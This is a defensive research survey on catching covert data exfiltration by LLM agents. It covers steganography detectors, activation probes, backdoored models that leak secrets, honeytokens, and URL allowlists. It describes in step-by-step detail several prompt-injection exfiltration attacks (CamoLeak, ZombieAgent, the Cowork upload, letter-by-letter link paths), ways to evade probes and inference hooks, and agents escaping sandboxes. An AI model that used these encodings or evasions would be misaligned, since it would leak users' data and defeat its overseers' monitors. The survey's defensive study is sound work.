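Revankar and colleagues (June 2026) report an AUC of 0.518 for perplexity. They give the same figure for three sets of test cases, so it is unclear where they measured it. On one of those sets, a detector that measured only the share of digits in the text reached an AUC of 0.874. Many attacks in that set used encodings such as hexadecimal, so the result is weak evidence about secrets hidden in prose, but it shows that perplexity is a poor representative of text-only detectors.

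They also trained DeBERTa, a small language model for classifying text, on eight families of encoding and tested it on a ninth, repeating this until each family had been left out once. Its AUC averaged 0.846 but fell to 0.295 on the worst family. That is worse than guessing, because the classifier usually scored harmless text as more suspicious than the encoded text. Reversing its scores would have given an AUC of 0.705, but a defender who has never seen the encoding can't know to reverse them.

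Dimgba and Williams' November 2026 study shows how much detection depends on the hiding method. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) divides these methods into those that modify an existing text and those that hide the message while generating one. Dimgba and Williams tested one of each, along with invisible characters. They compared 104 ordinary answers from two open models with versions of the same answers that contained a message. Their detector takes 17 measurements of a text, mostly of how probable it is according to two other small models, and a separate scanner checks for invisible characters.

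| Hiding method | Hidden bits | AUC | Messages flagged, with 1 of 104 ordinary answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of each token | 1 per token | 0.986 | 51 of 104 |
| Synonyms | 1 to 4 per answer | 0.725 | 1 of 104 |
| Invisible characters | 8 per answer | 1.000 | 104 of 104 |

At this threshold, the detector flagged synonym messages no more often than ordinary answers. A more sensitive threshold caught all the token-choice messages and about 70% of the synonym messages, but also flagged 35 of the 104 ordinary answers. Rewriting every answer would avoid the need to choose which ones to flag.

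The synonym method is slow, however. At four bits per answer, a 120-bit key needs at least 30 answers, and 52 of the 160 answers originally collected had no usable synonyms. A defender could add up the detector's scores over many answers. If the scores were independent and followed bell curves, 30 answers would catch about 99% of these leaks at a false-positive rate of 1%. That estimate is optimistic, because answers from one agent share a style and an attacker could leave some of them unaltered, but it still suggests that a defender should judge an agent's writing over weeks rather than one message at a time.

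The token-choice and synonym methods don't try to preserve the normal probabilities of words. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* tested a method that does. According to the research summary site Lantern, trained classifiers were right about its output 47.8% to 50.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and human readers did about as badly.

### No honest version to compare with

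All these tests had ordinary text from the same model for comparison, which a defender may not have. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026), Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues argue that classical detection needs a known distribution of message-free text, which isn't available for a language model's written reasoning. They propose measuring how much more useful a text is to a reader who knows the code than to one who doesn't. This doesn't require ordinary text, but a defender still has to find a reader or model that can use the hidden message.

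The same problem arises when a company downloads a model that someone has fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose). *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) studies models fine-tuned to take a secret in the prompt and hide it in their answers. A secret rule divides the vocabulary into two groups, and each token of the answer conveys one bit by which group it belongs to. The attacker only needs to see answers that the company publishes and doesn't need access to its systems.

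Comparing such a model with the original will reveal a difference, but any honestly fine-tuned model would also differ. Westphal and colleagues calculate that a model could hide 10 bits per token with a relative entropy of only about 0.04 bits per token, far less than fine-tuning normally causes. Their example makes hiding data look easier than it is, because it assumes that the token needed is always the second most likely one, with a probability of 30%. Hiding 10 bits per token would require 1,024 groups of tokens, and the most likely token in the required group would usually have a probability well below 30%.

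Their experiments, which hid one bit per token, are better evidence. For most of the models, perplexity and relative entropy changed no more than is typical of heavy fine-tuning, so a defender who saw only those two numbers could not have told whether the model was leaking.

### A probe on the activations

The MIRAGE monitor, by Revankar and colleagues, examines the model's activations while it writes. It uses a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the activations into a score between 0 and 1:

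score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, which has 3,584 numbers for Qwen-7B. The expression w·h multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. Training sets the weights and the constant so that the score is high when the model is encoding something and low otherwise.

1. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair asked a harmless question, and one also told the model to encode a piece of text and add it to the answer.
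2. They recorded the activations at every token of the answers, with 100 to 200 examples for each of nine families of encoding.
3. They trained the probe to distinguish the two kinds of answer.
4. In use, the monitor averages the score over every five consecutive tokens and raises an alarm if the highest average exceeds 0.307. Of 500 ordinary answers, 98.5% stayed below that level.

The probe was trained on eight families of encodings and tested on the ninth, with each family left out in turn, to see whether it recognises unfamiliar encodings. The average AUC was between 0.975 and 1.000 on all eight models. Mistral-7B had the lowest average, with AUCs of 0.762 for messages hidden in the paraphrase of a story, 0.873 for acrostics and 0.892 for synonyms. These encodings look most like ordinary prose, although the probe detected them well on the other models.

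The researchers also trained a similar probe on activations recorded while Qwen-7B read its finished answers. This probe's AUC was 0.903, compared with 0.997 for activations recorded while the model wrote them. They conclude that the activations from writing contain evidence of encoding that the finished text lacks.

Part of this gap may exist because the probe partly detects the instruction to encode something, which was in the model's context only when it wrote the encoded answers. This would not matter for prompt injection, where such an instruction is also present, but it would matter for a backdoored model that encodes data without being told to. One experiment suggests that the probe detects more than the instruction. When the researchers altered the activations along a direction related to the probe's, the encodings became 30% less accurate and harmless answers were unaffected.

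### Two signals in 126 scenarios

The researchers then tested MIRAGE on a Qwen-7B agent with five tools and secret credentials in its instructions, using 81 attacks and 45 harmless tasks. In 43 of the attacks, the model was supposed to have a tool do the encoding, so it might never write anything encoded itself. MIRAGE therefore combines the score during writing with a reading taken just before the model starts to write, which tends to be low when the model is about to hand the encoding to a tool.

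| Signal | AUC | Attacks flagged at fixed thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| During writing | 0.677 | 31 of 81 |
| Before writing | 0.913 | 60 of 81 |
| Both | 0.918 | 69 of 81 |

The score taken before writing accounts for nearly all of the combined AUC. Adding the score taken during writing raises the AUC by 0.005, which could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the combined figure runs from 0.857 to 0.957. At fixed thresholds, though, adding it led to the detection of nine more attacks.

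The model refused 27 of the attacks on its own, and the two signals together caught 50 of the other 54. That is a good result for so many kinds of encoding, but 45 harmless tasks are too few to show that the monitor would be practical. Even if none of them had raised an alarm, the true false-positive rate could have been as high as 6.4%. Honest programming agents also routinely hand work to tools, so the monitor needs testing on many more harmless tasks.

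### When encoding is part of the job

MIRAGE raised no false alarms on 1,489 ordinary answers from four models. Agents can have legitimate reasons to encode things, for example to attach an image to an email or debug a login system, so the researchers also tested three models on 46 harmless tasks involving encoding, such as explaining Base64 or writing an acrostic poem.

| Model | Average AUC on held-out encodings | False positives on harmless encoding tasks |
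|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.997 | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.975 | 18.8% |
| Phi-3.5 | 1.000 | 100% |

The monitor for Phi-3.5 was useless despite its perfect AUC. The model's activations distinguished encoding from ordinary writing, but they didn't distinguish theft from a lesson about Base64. A high AUC on held-out encodings therefore doesn't show that a monitor will work on a programming agent. Adding 200 explanations of encodings to the examples used to set the threshold reduced Mistral-7B's false-positive rate to below 5%, which would still be too high for checking every request.

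The 0% false-alarm rate for Qwen-7B also looks unreliable. It is based on at most 46 harmless tasks, and the highest score among them was 0.264, not far below the alarm level. In a separate test of ten similar tasks, apparently on the same model, the average scores were 0.72 for explanations and 0.76 for writing under constraints such as acrostics, both well above the alarm level.

All eight models are open and have at most 14 billion parameters, and most date from 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable. Their activations may not separate as neatly, and only the companies that run them could test this.

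A probe would also miss an attacker who corrupts the software that picks the tokens, the only attacker who can hide data perfectly. In this case, the model itself encodes nothing. Its activations depend only on the prompt and the tokens so far, and perfect hiding leaves the probabilities of those tokens unchanged, so the activations look just as they would without a message.

### Testing a model with planted secrets

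In two 2026 studies, each with different colleagues, Westphal used probes to test whether a downloaded model leaks secrets, instead of judging each answer. The tester gives the downloaded model and the original model many prompts with known secrets, records their activations as they answer, and trains a separate probe for each model to recover the secrets from its activations. Both models have the secret in their context, but a leaking model also has to use it to select its words, so the secret should be easier to recover from its activations than from the original's.

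In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, probes on the last layer recovered 95% to 100% of the hidden bits from most of the models fine-tuned to leak secrets, compared with about 60% from the original models. This required knowing how the model encoded the secret. Without that knowledge, probes still recovered a rough numerical representation of the secret more accurately from the fine-tuned models than from the originals, but the difference was smaller and was unclear for one version of Ministral-8B.

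*Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each model had learned to hide a four-character secret in 32 tokens of ordinary-looking text, and got every bit right in 37.5% to 61.5% of answers. A linear probe caught every model except Qwen3-14B, and a small neural network caught every model except Llama-3.1-8B, so together they caught all five.

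Each probe's threshold gives a false-positive rate of 5% on the original models, so using both could raise the combined rate to up to 10%. The rate could also differ for honestly fine-tuned models, which a company would mostly be testing. Models trained to avoid such probes escaped both, but test prompts that left little freedom in wording exposed them again.

A rate of 10% is tolerable when a company tests each downloaded model only once. But the company needs a copy of the original model and prompts that trigger the leak. These models hid a secret only in response to certain kinds of prompt, and some trained on one style of prompt almost never leaked when given another.

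## Do canary tokens still work when the agent encodes what it sends?

Some canary tokens, also called honeytokens, still work when the agent encodes what it sends. A passive canary is a marked string that a scanner looks for in what the agent sends, so the agent can get it past the scanner by encoding it. An active canary is a fake key, document or address that raises an alarm when someone uses it. Disguising a stolen key doesn't prevent the alarm, because the thief has to decode the key before logging in with it.

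### Looking for a marked string

*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) describes a passive design for assistants that answer questions from a private collection of documents. The software adds meaningless marker strings to each passage it retrieves and treats a marker in the answer as a sign that someone is copying out the documents. False alarms should be rare because a harmless answer would not normally contain a marker.

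Missed leaks are a bigger problem. A model can encode the canary token, or reveal the surrounding text without it. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, built a document assistant and wrote 11,000 prompts that made it reveal its instructions. They concluded that the canary checks in two open-source tools, Vigil and Rebuff, were ineffective at detecting such leaks.

In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, a scan for canaries in the model's answers caught 30% of single-turn attacks and raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. When the attacker spread the leak over a long conversation, the scan caught 3 of 50 (6%). It took two milliseconds, so it is worth running as a check for careless leaks. The scan could also decode common encodings before searching for canaries, but not ones it wasn't programmed to handle.

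### From planting to alarm

The security company Rapid7 (2016) explained how to make an active canary with Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The defender creates a valid key for an account with no permissions. Every attempt to use the key fails and triggers an alarm. Bourke and Grzelak (2018), in *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, point out that AWS keys make good bait because a thief can use a real one to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. People also leave these keys in many places, including old chat messages, so a planted one doesn't look odd.

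Suppose the API key in the running example belongs to a service of this kind.

1. The defender creates an account without permissions and a key for it, KEY-70318, in the same format as the real KEY-12345.
2. The harness keeps the real key to itself and adds it to approved calls. It puts only the decoy in the model's context, and records that this session received KEY-70318.
3. The malicious page induces the agent to run a program that encrypts the key so that only the attacker can read it, and sends the result to the attacker's server. A text search finds nothing.
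4. The attacker decrypts the string and tries to use KEY-70318.
5. The service refuses and alerts the defender, giving the key, the time and the network address of the attempt.
6. The defender looks up which session received KEY-70318 and reads its log, which should contain the malicious page.

Step 2 follows the design in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, where real credentials stay with the software that runs the tools, so the decoy is the only key the agent can leak.

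An active canary also avoids most of the base-rate problem from the first section, because it doesn't classify the company's million daily requests and so can't raise false alarms about them.

### What the alarm proves

Nobody guesses a random 20-character key, so the login attempt proves that someone has obtained it, but not that the agent sent it. The key could also have come from a log file, a backup or the company that runs the model.

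A large 2026 study found leaks of the last kind. Moore reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) that the security company Dragos sent AI services two million prompts containing canary tokens. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake AWS keys tied to an empty account, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Over about four months, use of these decoys exposed breaches at at least three inference providers (companies that run models for others). Cornelißen's *Dragos* (2026) adds that none of the three had noticed its breach, although the earliest dated from mid-July. OpenRouter, which passes prompts on to many such providers, then removed three of them.

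This is good evidence for active canaries, because Dragos detected the thefts without monitoring the providers' networks. It doesn't give a detection rate, since other thieves may have read prompts without touching the decoys. An alarm can also mislead. A company that used one of these providers and planted a decoy in its agent's context might have searched the agent's requests for a leak that happened at the provider.

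Dragos could trace each alarm to a single prompt because every prompt had its own decoys. If all of a company's agents share one decoy, an alarm shows only that one of them, or something connected to them, has leaked. Unique decoys take some managing. According to Dark Reading's *Hunting Cybercriminals with AWS Honey Tokens*, an AWS account could have 5,000 users with two keys each, or 10,000 decoys. A company with 10,000 agent sessions a day would fill an account every day unless it deleted old decoys, and a deleted decoy can't trigger an alarm if a thief tries it months later.

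Even a unique decoy leaves two questions open:

- **Which route the key took:** the alarm identifies the session but not the request. Replaying the session with a different decoy, as in the swap test, might find it.
- **What else the thief has:** if a customer file left in the same encrypted message, the alarm gives no sign of it. The safest assumption is that everything the agent read in that session has gone.

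The network address in the alert may not help much either. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a thief who used rented Google servers to take 53 fake AWS keys from decoy machines over six days. One attempt to use a key came from a server that had never contacted any of the decoys.

### Five decoys among fifty credentials

Many agents can read real credentials as well as decoys, and then the alarm depends on which ones they take. Suppose an agent has access to 50 credentials, of which 5 are decoys, and takes 10 at random. The chance that it takes at least one decoy is

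1 − (45/50 × 44/49 × … × 36/41) ≈ 1 − 0.31 = 0.69

The chance falls quickly when the agent takes fewer.

| Credentials taken | Chance that at least one is a decoy |
|---|---|
| 20, at random | 93% |
| 10, at random | 69% |
| 5, at random | 42% |
| 3, at random | 28% |
| 1, at random | 10% |
| Only the one the task needs | 0% |

With an active canary, the chance of detection depends on how many credentials the thief tries. A thief who steals ten and tries five of them at random has a 42% chance of setting off the alarm.

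For a single credential, *Caught in the Act(ivation)* gives the chance of detection as

k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where m is the number of real credentials, k the number of decoys and β the chance of missing a decoy that has leaked. For a passive canary, β is close to 1 if the agent uses an encoding the scanner can't undo. For an active canary, β is the chance that the thief never tries the key. Even if β were zero, a 90% chance of catching one random theft would take 405 decoys alongside the 45 real credentials.

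The formula assumes that the agent can't tell which credentials are real. If a label or a tool shows which key works, an attacker can ask for that key, and no number of decoys will help. For example, an injected page could ask for "the key you use for payments". Keeping real keys out of the context, as in step 2 above, is therefore a much better defence than adding decoys next to them.

### Agents that ignore the bait, and agents that take it

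In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys on agents attacking a server with protected records. A debugging page on the server revealed a real key by mistake, and the decoys were in other places, such as a fake backup file. In two sessions, a model with 9.7 billion parameters took the real key, exported the records in six requests and never touched a decoy.

Ghifiardi then put a decoy key on the debugging page itself and compared this with removing the page. A smaller model attacked each version 20 times.

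| Debugging page | Records exported | Agent identified and blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reveals a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Fixing the mistake prevented the theft with or without the decoy, which added only detection. The 19 out of 20 result is probably close to a best case, because the instructions told the agent where to find the debugging page. An agent with a direct route to what it wants has no reason to explore, so a decoy has to be on that route.

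Agents that do explore run into decoys more often. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that an automated attack framework touched a canary in all 59 runs in AWS, usually within five minutes. Tracebit sells canaries and ran the test itself, so where it placed the canaries may explain part of the result.

Honest agents can trigger decoys too. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an agent with legitimate access had the correct key in its instructions, but it visited the debugging page anyway, chose the key it found there, and was blocked. One small test can't establish a false-positive rate, but it casts doubt on the common assumption that only a compromised agent would touch a decoy. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), for example, adds decoy tools with names like `admin_shell` to an agent's list of tools, and treats any call to one as proof of a prompt injection, with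 100% precision. An honest agent with no other options left might well try such a tool.

Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as a 15-minute block. In the running example, an honest agent might also write the decoy into a call to the real service. The harness should replace the decoy with the real key in those calls, or each one will trigger a false alarm.

None of these experiments had agents encode what they stole. An active canary should work just as well in that case, but no one seems to have measured how many disguised leaks by agents it would expose.

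### Thieves who never log in

How often thieves use stolen keys depends on what they want. Dark Reading reports an 83% chance that someone will use an AWS key posted publicly on GitHub. Kaduri and Braun (2023) left keys in several places for Orca Security's *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report*. Within two minutes, someone used a key left on GitHub. Attackers reached a decoy server within four minutes, but nobody tried the key planted on it.

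People who search GitHub for keys intend to use them. A thief who wants a customer list may never try the key that came with it, and when an agent leaks data by misjudging its task, there may be no thief involved. The 83% figure is therefore probably too high for leaks by agents, and there seems to be no comparable figure for keys taken from an agent's context.

An active canary also raises the alarm only after the data has been taken, but that can still be sooner than most breaches are discovered. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) cites estimates that data breaches take six to eight months to discover on average, whereas the thief hrbrmstr observed tried the keys within ten seconds of taking them.

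An alarm is most useful if it comes before the thief uses the real credentials. A thief who has one real key and one decoy, and tries them in random order, will try the decoy first half the time. A script may try the other key a moment later, so the defender has to cancel real keys automatically, which can be fast enough. In Ghifiardi's test on Google's cloud, after a login to a decoy service, the system refused the attacker's next request within about 0.3 seconds, while an honest client completed all 100 of its requests.

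Thieves may also learn to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an AI attacker that identified 97% of open-source honeypots, which are entire decoy systems, when its instructions described what to look for, and 19% when they didn't. A decoy key contains far fewer clues than a whole system, but one with the wrong length or prefix would be easy to spot.

The usual response is to generate more realistic decoys. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* counts how often one character follows another in real credentials of each format and generates decoys with similar patterns. It adds random noise to the counts so that the decoys reveal little about any one real credential. *PHANTOM* (2026) tailors decoys to the organisation that plants them. Realistic decoys have been hard to make even for passwords. In 2013, researchers proposed honeywords, which are decoy passwords stored next to the real one.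 Das and Kundu (2025) write in *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* that no major login platform has adopted them, and that making the decoys as plausible as the real password is one of the unsolved problems.

An agent's suspicion can also help the defender. *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) quotes OpenAI's advice, given after its own agents broke into another company, that honeytokens could slow such agents down by making them unsure whether a credential is safe to use. That seems plausible for an agent trying to avoid detection, but a thief's script that tries every key within seconds is unlikely to slow down.

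### Raising the alarm when the agent reads the decoy

A scanner can also look for a passive canary in what the model reads, before the agent can encode it. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) presents this method for agents that go beyond their task. The defender puts decoys where the agent should never look, such as folders outside its sandbox. Software called an inference hook checks each prompt on its way to the model. If the agent has opened one of those folders and the next prompt contains a decoy, the hook blocks the prompt.

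Anthropic tested honeytokens on recordings of agents in 26 kinds of sandbox, each with a deliberate weakness. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* that the agents escaped in 1,294 of 1,753 sessions, and that honeytokens would have blocked a prompt in 1,209 of those (93%). The 93% figure covers escapes, many of which may not have involved data theft. Because the researchers applied the check to finished sessions, no agent could respond to a blocked prompt.

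A real agent might get around the block by reading a file with a command that also encodes the contents. The prompt then contains only the encoded version, and the hook finds no match. Anthropic warns that an agent may try this after its subagents, the helper agents it starts, fail when they read a honeytoken. Anthropic's software therefore includes the honeytoken in the error message, so the hook also blocks the main agent if it copies the message into its next prompt.

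An attacker who learns one of the strings can slip it into text the company's agents will read, and the hook will block the agents until the company replaces the string. Active canaries don't have this problem. The method also can't protect a key that belongs in the context, like the one in the running example, because the hook would block every prompt.

### Documents and personal facts

A decoy document can serve as an active canary by contacting the defender's server when someone opens it. This often fails with language models. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) points out that services typically remove active content from files before passing them to a model, so the document never makes contact. A decoy key or web address in the document's text would survive, and the Dragos study relied on this. However, an honest agent might open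 the address just to be thorough.

Personal facts are harder still, because a home address or a diagnosis can't be used to log in. The closest substitute is a fake person. *WiP* (2024) describes an experiment by Shabtai and colleagues in which students played bankers who could earn extra commission by improperly referring customers to a private lender. The researchers added fake loan requests that promised large commissions. When fakes made up 20% of the list, the researchers detected all of the improper referrals.

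Part of that success came from how likely a banker was to pick a fake. A banker who referred ten customers at random from such a list would have an 89% chance of including at least one, and these fakes were especially tempting. The researchers could also observe every referral, whereas a company whose agent leaks a customer's address usually can't see what the thief does with it.

The company can detect some uses of a stolen customer list by giving each fake customer an email address or phone number that nobody else has. A message or call to one of them would then alert the company. This should catch thieves who contact the people on the list, but not those who only read it or sell it to a buyer who doesn't contact them either. The fake customers also interfere with the agent's legitimate work, since it may send them invoices or count them in a sales report.

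Decoys are even harder to use in an assistant that works for one person. If a false home address is stored next to the true one, the assistant could send a delivery to the wrong place, and a thief who took both addresses might never do anything the user would notice. No one seems to have measured how often false personal facts planted in an agent's memory have exposed a theft.

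## How much can still leak when destinations and outputs are restricted?

A defender who can't detect every disguised leak can still limit how much an agent can send. No limit on a useful agent reduces the amount to zero, because an outsider who observes any of the agent's choices can learn something from them. But a good limit makes theft much slower, and the defender can often calculate how much slower.

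### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. The surest rule is total isolation, under which the program may not call any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical because even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can leak data.

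Some leaks use a channel that has to stay open. An owner who charges for a program's use must get a copy of the bill, and the program can encode data in it. Lampson estimated that a restricted format would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take much more. His example of a covert channel was a program that signals by how heavily it loads the computer, which another program on the same machine can measure. No matter how faint the effect is, the two programs can use a shared code to get the message through, though more slowly.

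An agent's web requests resemble the bill. The agent can't do its work without them, and some of them may reach an attacker.

Lampson proposed letting the customer determine everything that goes into such a channel. For example, the customer would calculate the bill from published prices, and the operating system would hold the program to a fixed pattern of computer use, slowing it down if necessary. He recognised that this could require a lot of resources, and suggested a less demanding alternative of accepting some leakage and limiting the channel's capacity. Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 paper that closing covert channels seemed to slow a system down unreasonably, according to lecture notes from Purdue University.

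### Approved domains

A domain allowlist is the loosest of the common restrictions on destinations, because the agent can still request any URL on an approved domain. If the agent can choose 200 characters of the URL from a 64-character alphabet, one request can carry 1,200 bits, enough for ten random 120-bit keys. The allowlist therefore protects data only if no attacker can receive what the agent sends to an approved domain.

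A small programming error can break that condition. Claude Code used to check only whether a site's name began with a trusted name, according to Sonatype's *CVE 2026 24052*. An attacker who owned example.com could have passed the check with `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com`. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.111.

Redirects are a more general problem. OpenAI points out that many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on an approved domain and end at the attacker's server. A proxy can check every step of a redirect, but it can't check a request that an approved server makes by itself, such as the one Bing made in SearchLeak. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used tool for isolating code, that also let data leave through an approved server.

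The attacker may also have an account on an approved site. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes such a case in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only approved domains, which must include Anthropic's own api.anthropic.com. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the domain was approved.

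Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant", since it gives the agent every function the approved domains offer. The company added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry that machine's session token. This works for a service Anthropic runs, but a customer who approves GitHub or a file-sharing site would need a similar rule for each one, and would have to know every way that site accepts data.

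Even a leaky allowlist is worth having, because the model may not refuse to send the data. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the employee's AWS credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. There was no prompt injection for a filter to detect, since the instructions came from the user. Blocking unknown destinations would have stopped the request.

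### A picture for each letter

A content-security policy is an allowlist, sent with a web page, of the domains from which the browser may load images and other content. Microsoft used one in May 2023 to stop Bing Chat from leaking data through image addresses, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red.

GitHub's particularly strict policy allows images only from its own domains. Images from other sites have to pass through Camo, a GitHub server that fetches an address only if GitHub has already signed it. An AI assistant can't produce the signature, so it can't write private data into an image address and have Camo fetch it.

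Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how a researcher got around this in June 2025. He had GitHub sign one image address for each letter and symbol, then put the list in an invisible comment on a proposed code change. When someone asked GitHub's Copilot Chat about the change, the assistant read the comment, looked up text in that person's private projects and displayed it as a row of transparent one-pixel images, one for each character. The browser loaded the images in order, and Camo's requests to the researcher's server spelled out the text. A random number at the end of each address kept the browser from reusing an image it had already loaded.

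The private data was encoded entirely in the choice and order of the images. Every image address was on an approved domain, had a valid signature and contained none of the data. To fix the flaw, GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat altogether by 14 August 2025.

### Exact addresses only

OpenAI blocked the ShadowLeak attack by letting ChatGPT open web addresses only exactly as it had received them. This is a large improvement over a domain allowlist because the agent can no longer write 1,200 bits into a request, though it can still choose which address to open.

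Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, used that choice. The attacker's email contained a prepared address for each letter and digit, plus one for a space, and told ChatGPT to open them in the order that spelled the private data. Radware also prepared numbered versions of the addresses, such as one for an "a" in each of ten positions, so the characters could be put back in order. Covering ten positions takes 360 addresses for the letters and digits.

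Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it 81 days later. According to the news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now refuses to open links from emails unless the links meet certain conditions, such as appearing in a well-known public index.

OpenAI's general rule, published on 28 January 2026, is that ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if the company's crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler is a program that explores the public web as a search engine does, with no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the crawler hasn't recorded the address, OpenAI's software either prompts the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation. According to Embrace The Red, ChatGPT also accepts addresses that the user has typed into the chat.

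A sequence of addresses can spell out a secret from a conversation even if every address existed before the conversation began. The new rule is based on the reasoning that an existing address can't contain such a secret, which is true only of a single address. Rehberger points out that anyone with a large blog probably already has 36 pages in the index and can assign a letter or digit to each. He described this method in 2023, more than two years before ZombieAgent, and OpenAI's technical paper on the rule acknowledges it. An attacker could also assign whole words to thousands of pages.

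Rehberger also worries that some developers at OpenAI won't know about the check or apply it. Any feature that loads addresses without the check could still leak data. An earlier version of the check was missing from ChatGPT's apps for Mac and iPhone.

### Links that spell out a name

Anthropic introduced a similar rule for Claude in September 2025. Claude's tool for reading web pages, web_fetch, can't open an address that the model composed itself. As of mid-2026, according to Anthropic's developer documentation *Web fetch tool*, an address had to come from the user, the result of a tool that the developer runs, or an earlier search or fetched page, and could have at most 250 characters.

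When the tool came out, Willison (2025) wished Anthropic had been stricter and let the agent open only addresses from the user's own prompts. That restriction is close to Lampson's remedy, since the user would determine the contents of every request, but it would also prevent the agent from opening its own search results.

The permission to follow links from fetched pages turned out to be the weak point. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, recounts an attack that Ayush Paul published in July 2026:

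1. Claude opened Paul's website while it had access to memories of the user's past conversations.
2. The site presented itself as protected against abuse and claimed that AI assistants had to identify their user by finding the user's profile. It displayed this page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the site would have found nothing odd.
3. The page had a link for each letter. Claude followed the one for the first letter of the user's name.
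4. The next page had a link for each possible second letter, and so on. The server created these pages as Claude asked for them.
5. The server's log ended up containing the whole name.

Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. White Cloud Security reproduces part of the log, which runs from `/a` and `/ay` to `/ayush-paul`. Claude wrote none of these addresses itself, but the last one contained the user's name.

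Anthropic replied that it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped web_fetch from following links in the pages it fetches. OpenAI's rule would have made this attack harder, because the crawler would have had to visit each page on the path beforehand. But web_fetch did not need an index, so it could open a page published a minute earlier.

After the fix, Claude can still choose which search results to open, and an attacker whose pages are among them can see which of those pages it opens. If Claude is also allowed to open addresses from an email that one of the developer's tools has read, a list of addresses like ZombieAgent's could leak data that way, unless another defence stops it.

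### Reading from a stored copy

The strictest option that still allows some browsing is to send no live requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes Lockdown Mode, which does this by letting ChatGPT read web pages only from copies that OpenAI has stored. A malicious page can still influence which copy ChatGPT reads next, but that choice no longer produces a request that the attacker can observe. OpenAI introduced the mode for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June.

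Data may still leak by other routes when ChatGPT is in Lockdown Mode. In a company's workspace, administrators decide which connected apps ChatGPT can use in this mode. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, advises against any action that writes data where an outsider might be able to read it, even in a trusted app. The mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI says the mode substantially reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't guarantee that it will prevent one.

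### How many visits a secret takes

As in the first section, a free choice among N pages carries log₂ N bits per visit. N counts only the pages whose visits the attacker can observe, usually because they are on the attacker's own site, and not the billions of other pages in OpenAI's index.

A ten-digit number, such as a phone number, has 10¹⁰ possible values, so it contains up to log₂ 10¹⁰ ≈ 33.2 bits. With 36 pages to choose from, each visit carries log₂ 36 ≈ 5.17 bits, so the agent needs at least 7 visits (33.2 / 5.17 ≈ 6.4). ZombieAgent would have needed ten, because it used one visit per digit and left the 26 pages for letters unused. An agent can reach the minimum of 7 by converting the number to base 36, which is easy if it can run code. With 1,000 pages, each visit carries almost 10 bits, and 4 visits are enough.

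Rehberger suggests two ways to make such attacks harder. The harness could store each page for a few minutes, so that a second visit never reaches the attacker's server, or it could forbid the agent to open the same address twice in a session. The two measures have almost the same effect on what the attacker observes. The number of possible sequences of k visits falls from Nᵏ to

N × (N − 1) × … × (N − k + 1)

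which is only a little smaller when N is much larger than k. If requests also arrive out of order, as they can when a browser loads several images at once, the attacker learns only which pages the agent opened. The table gives the number of visits that are enough for any value of the secret.

| What the attacker observes | Ten-digit number, 36 pages | Ten-digit number, 1,000 pages | 120-bit key, 36 pages | 120-bit key, 1,000 pages |
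|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every visit, in order | 7 | 4 | 24 | 13 |
| Only the first visit to each page, in order | 7 | 4 | 28 | 13 |
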